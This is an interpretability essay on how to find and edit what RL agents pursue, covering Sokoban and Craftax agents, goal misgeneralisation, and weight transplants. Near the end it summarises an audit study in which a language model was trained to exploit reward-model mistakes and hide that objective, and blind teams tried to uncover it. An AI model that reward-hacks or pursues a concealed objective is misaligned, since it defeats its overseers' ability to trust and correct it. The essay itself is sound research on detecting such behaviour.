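Suppose a probe shows with certainty that the FAR.AI agent is going to put a box on square (3,5). That square is a target in the game, it appears as a red pixel in the input image, and pushing a box onto a square like it earned a reward in training. The probe would give the same reading whether the agent was pursuing boxes on target squares, boxes on red pixels, or boxes on the kind of square that earned a reward in training.

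The same would be true of CoinRun. If the agent had stored the last square of the level as its target, a researcher could have decoded that square perfectly and still not known whether the agent was going there for the coin or to reach the end of the level.

*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent*, a 2024 update on a project inspired by Wentworth's proposal, separates three tasks: deciding what the agent should pursue, finding out how the agent would encode it, and locating whatever sets the aim of its search. Finding a stored target square in a Sokoban agent would complete the third task, but only for aims that consist of a square. A researcher could change the target from (3,5) to (6,2) but could not write "leave the boxes alone", because the variable can only hold a square.

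Reading targets over many levels would help somewhat, since the researcher could look for what the chosen squares have in common. In ordinary levels, though, the squares share every property that coincided in training, so the researcher couldn't tell which one the agent was using. Reading targets would be most useful in levels where the candidate criteria pick out different squares. If an agent fails to reach the intended square, its behaviour may not show whether it was pursuing another square or got stuck on the way to the right one. A target that the researcher could read in advance would distinguish the two.

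### Objectives that exist only in the weights

If the network has only routes and a fixed evaluation, a monitor can still see what the agent is about to do. That could be enough to block a plan that ends in obvious harm. It would not explain why the agent chose that plan, so it would give little warning of what the agent will prefer in untested situations. The researcher would have to study the weights or the agent's choices to learn that.

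*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a post from 2025, tried to change an agent's goals through both its activations and its weights. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. Linear probes on the activations could predict the next item the agent would gather or make, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, because the situation usually made the next step clear. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not change what the agent pursued.

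Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as one only for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. When the author transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

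The author interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, because nothing suggested a general search that could work toward any goal. The small number of weights is also less striking given that the retraining penalised large changes to them. A successful transplant shows where a new preference can be added, but the network's original preference may be stored elsewhere.

The post describes retargeting as infeasible in the Sokoban environment, presumably because the game offers only one kind of thing to pursue. Researchers could add another by retraining the FAR.AI agent to push boxes onto blue squares. They could then transplant the weights that changed most and see where they are. If those weights were mostly in the filters that start and stop routes, and the kernels that extend routes had hardly changed, the criterion would be at least partly separable within the weights.

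### Inferring a criterion from choices

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, inferred what agents value from the choices they make. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 had a second stage of training on a red or black object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

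They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = *σ*(score(A) − score(B)),

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For pairs they had left out when fitting the scores, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7% of the time. Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences among objects that had never earned them a reward, but they largely did.

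Agents trained in two stages kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new features. The final objective therefore depended on the order of training as well as the last reward.

Brown and Young also found that shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one case. When an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The two studies used different networks and objects, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show how hard it is to predict from the reward alone which feature an agent will pursue.

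The scores summarise behaviour, and an agent could behave as they describe without storing any of them. It might choose one object and then find a route to it, or develop routes to both and follow the stronger one. The difference may not matter for predicting what the agent will do, but it matters for changing its objective, because the scores don't show what to edit.

Training can also focus on informative levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret on levels where doing so fails to achieve the intended goal, so training concentrates on those levels. In grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly generated levels, although they did not always find the ideal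 policy. They can correct an agent's confusion between the proxy and the intended goal only if some available level would reveal it.

### Separating two criteria in Sokoban

Ordinary Sokoban levels can't distinguish the goal "cover every red pixel" from the goal "give every box the solved colour", because whenever a box reaches a target in the FAR.AI agent's picture, the red pixel disappears and the box changes to the solved colour.

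A researcher could test whether an agent pursues covered red pixels or solved-looking boxes by changing the image it sees without changing the game itself. Suppose the agent has to push a box along a corridor to a red target at the far end. Halfway along, the researcher changes the box to the solved colour and leaves the red pixel unchanged. An agent that pursues covered red pixels should keep pushing, while one that pursues solved-looking boxes should leave the box in the corridor. The level should contain another unfinished box, so that an agent that abandons the first has something else to do.

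The picture would be unlike anything in training, and that alone might make the agent stop. In one set of control levels, the researcher would therefore change the box to an unfamiliar, meaningless colour. In another set, a box that really was on a target would block the only way through, to test whether the agent can push a solved box when it has to.

Unlike the moves alone, the path channels would show whether the agent still had its plan. If the route from the box disappeared within a few ticks of the colour change, the agent would have dropped the plan. If the route remained but the agent still wandered off, it would have failed to carry the plan out. Because the network starts routes from both boxes and targets, the route might also disappear at the box's end and survive at the target's end. Neither criterion would then describe the network well, because it would have one rule for boxes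 and another for targets, and nothing in training had required the two to agree.

### When the target is an anchor

Researchers can redirect an agent by moving an anchor and still not know everything it pursues. Mini and colleagues describe the maze network's cheese channels as part of its "retargetable goal representations", and their edits did redirect the agent some of the time. But the same network also heads for the top-right corner, and nobody has found channels that mark the corner as a target. An auditor who read only the cheese channels would find the goal the designers intended but miss that the agent also pursues the corner.

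Moving an anchor could still be a practical way to control an agent. If the target marks in the Sokoban network turned out to be anchors, a researcher could send boxes to any reachable square by marking it. But this would work only for the kinds of target the network already builds routes to, so a successful redirection is evidence only about those targets. Evidence for a general goal variable would have to come from edits with effects that moving an anchor couldn't produce, such as making the agent keep boxes away from marked squares.

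### From Sokoban to large models

The FAR.AI network has about 1.3 million parameters. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, 0.8 million of them are in the stage that turns the finished state into a move, which leaves roughly half a million for planning. The network's targets are visible, its activations line up with the board, and its reward never changed. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other architectures and games may lead to quite different algorithms.

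A criterion that never varied in training is equally hard to find in a model of any size.

The lack of evidence for a separate target is less likely to carry over to language models. A Sokoban agent always has the same job, but people give a language model a different task in each conversation, so representing the current task should be useful, much as it is useful for Claude to represent the rhyme it is writing towards. Wentworth makes a similar point about people, who can take on almost any job and work out how to do it. Reading what a large model is currently trying to do might therefore be easier than reading a box's destination in Sokoban. Whatever makes the model carry out the task, or quietly do something else, would be closer to a criterion, and it could stay the same in every conversation. It may also reflect several stages of training, since Brown and Young's small agents kept preferences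 from an earlier stage.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find such an objective. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit systematic mistakes in the scoring. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three used searches of the training data, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which did not find the objective, had no access to the weights or the training data.

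The three teams found something close to a criterion in a model that researchers had first taught about reward models' mistakes through written text. The model therefore had concepts for its objective, and these could be active in some contexts and inactive in others, which gave the auditors a contrast to find. An objective that arose from reward alone might have no such concepts, so the result may be less encouraging than it looks beside the Sokoban results.

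Researchers could easily run a similar audit in Sokoban. They would train some agents to cover red pixels and others to give boxes the solved colour, using altered levels in which an agent can do one without the other. The auditors would receive the trained networks and only ordinary levels, where all the agents behave alike, and would have to sort the agents by criterion using their activations and weights. Because each agent would have had a single criterion throughout training, it would have been under no more pressure to represent that criterion than the original agent was.
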